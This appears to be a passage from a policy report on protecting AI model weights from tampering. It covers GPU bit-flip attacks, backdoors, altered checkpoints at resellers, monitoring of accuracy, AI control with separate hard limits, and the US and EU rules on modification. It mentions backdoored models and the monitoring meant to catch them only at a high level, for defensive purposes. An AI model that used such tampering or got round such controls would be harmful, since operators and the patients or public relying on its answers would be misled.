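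The two notices also differ on which cards are at risk. EGI SVG told sites that the A100, H100 and B200 were not affected because they use HBM. The evidence shows only that nobody has publicly demonstrated the attack on those cards. EGI SVG also named the L40S as a problem, but Lin and colleagues later found no bit flips on the closely related L40. A university with limited time should start with the four cards on which GPUThor worked, especially where several people share a card.

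Neither notice mentions model weights. A university that serves a model from its cluster should also reload the model from a clean copy on a different machine after an unexplained reset or a burst of memory errors. Most academic jobs load their weights afresh and finish within days, so a hidden change is more likely to spoil an experiment than to harm the public.

### Device makers

A device maker should spend the most on protecting its update system, and no single employee should be able to sign a new model. Devices should also check a model's digest each time they load it, as Agyemang and colleagues recommended for Apple's phones.

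An app developer has less control over the device, but can block simple repackaging with little effort by making the app verify its own signature.

### Medicine, defence and infrastructure

Hospitals, armed forces and utilities have the most to lose from a wrong answer, but many of them buy access to a model and never hold the weights, so they depend on their suppliers for most technical defences. Their first precaution should be to buy from the developer or a host it has authorised, rather than from an unofficial reseller.

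They can also test the service themselves. Suppose a hospital draws 200 past cases at random each week and asks the model for a diagnosis. If the model is normally right 84% of the time, the standard error of the weekly score is

√(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 200) = 0.026

Chance alone will typically move the score by about 2.6 percentage points. A fall to 37%, like the one Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found at resellers of Gemini, would be unmistakable. A five-point fall in any one week could easily be chance, but would become clear if it continued. A backdoor would probably not show up at all, so the hospital still needs doctors to check important answers.

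Government users may be worth more effort to an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64% of American federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Department of Defense's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. A state might attempt a difficult and expensive attack on such a target. A defence ministry that runs its own models should therefore take the same precautions as a developer and also defend against Rowhammer.

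When nobody can be sure that a model is sound, Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, in which the operator monitors what the model does and blocks harmful actions. This can help whether the attacker poisoned the training data, replaced the checkpoint or flipped a bit. A water company, for example, could enforce a maximum water pressure with separate equipment that the model cannot change. Banerjee and Aarne consider AI control underdeveloped, but operators can set simple limits like this one without waiting for further research.

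### Laws on modification

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks that address both modification and theft of model weights. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the frameworks must cover "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The requirement applies to threats from inside and outside the company.

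The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act does not define "unreleased". On an ordinary reading, the word covers a closed model that the public can use but not download, and excludes openly published weights.

Both laws require developers to describe their precautions but largely let them choose which ones to take. New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A developer whose framework promised to hash weights in memory could therefore be fined for failing to do so, which might lead a cautious company to promise less.

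New York's law places its duties on developers. The New York State Senate's text defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", using more than 10²⁶ operations. This excludes companies that only host someone else's model, and models trained with less computing power, however capable. The duty to publish a framework applies only if the developer and its affiliates also have annual revenue above $500 million.

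One clause in New York's law mentions penalties for "any person" who operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure statement. But only large frontier developers must file that statement, so the clause probably doesn't apply to ordinary hosts. The law also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

Like California, New York counts unauthorised modification of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

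Members of the public can report incidents in both states, and a hosting company that discovered an altered model could do so voluntarily. New York also lets a developer argue that someone else caused the harm, so a host could be blamed for an incident it had no duty to report.

### The European code and company frameworks

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models puts more emphasis on secrecy. Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the code's security commitment as protection against "unauthorised releases or access, and/or model theft". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes it in much the same way, and neither account mentions modification of the weights.

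Much of the code's security advice would still help, because an intruder normally needs unauthorised access before changing weights. The code also covers insider threats and access to unreleased weights through software interfaces. The clearest gap concerns an employee who is allowed to change a model and does so for a hidden purpose. A company could address that under insider threats, but the summary includes no specific instruction to do so.

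The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with binding duties in the EU AI Act. The relevant part, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Hosting a model does not in itself make a company one of these providers.

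According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. The Act's separate cybersecurity rules for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical devices, do cover attempts by outsiders to alter a system's outputs or performance, but they apply mainly to the provider of the finished system. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and lists data poisoning among the risks that set AI apart from other software.

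Developers' own frameworks have also tended to focus on theft. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that Anthropic had deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3, one of the company's safety levels. Anthropic had introduced that level's security measures to make weights harder to steal. California's law now requires large developers to cover modification too, so customers can check whether a framework names specific measures against it, such as signed checkpoints or checks of the weights in memory.

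Banerjee and Aarne propose voluntary US security standards for AI integrity and a centre where developers and national security agencies could share information about threats. Both would help frontier developers, but they deliberately leave less advanced models out of their proposals. A hospital that rents a server for a small open model would still have to rely on its contract, which could require the host to keep ECC on, give notice before changing the model, and report any suspected tampering whether or not a patient has been hurt.
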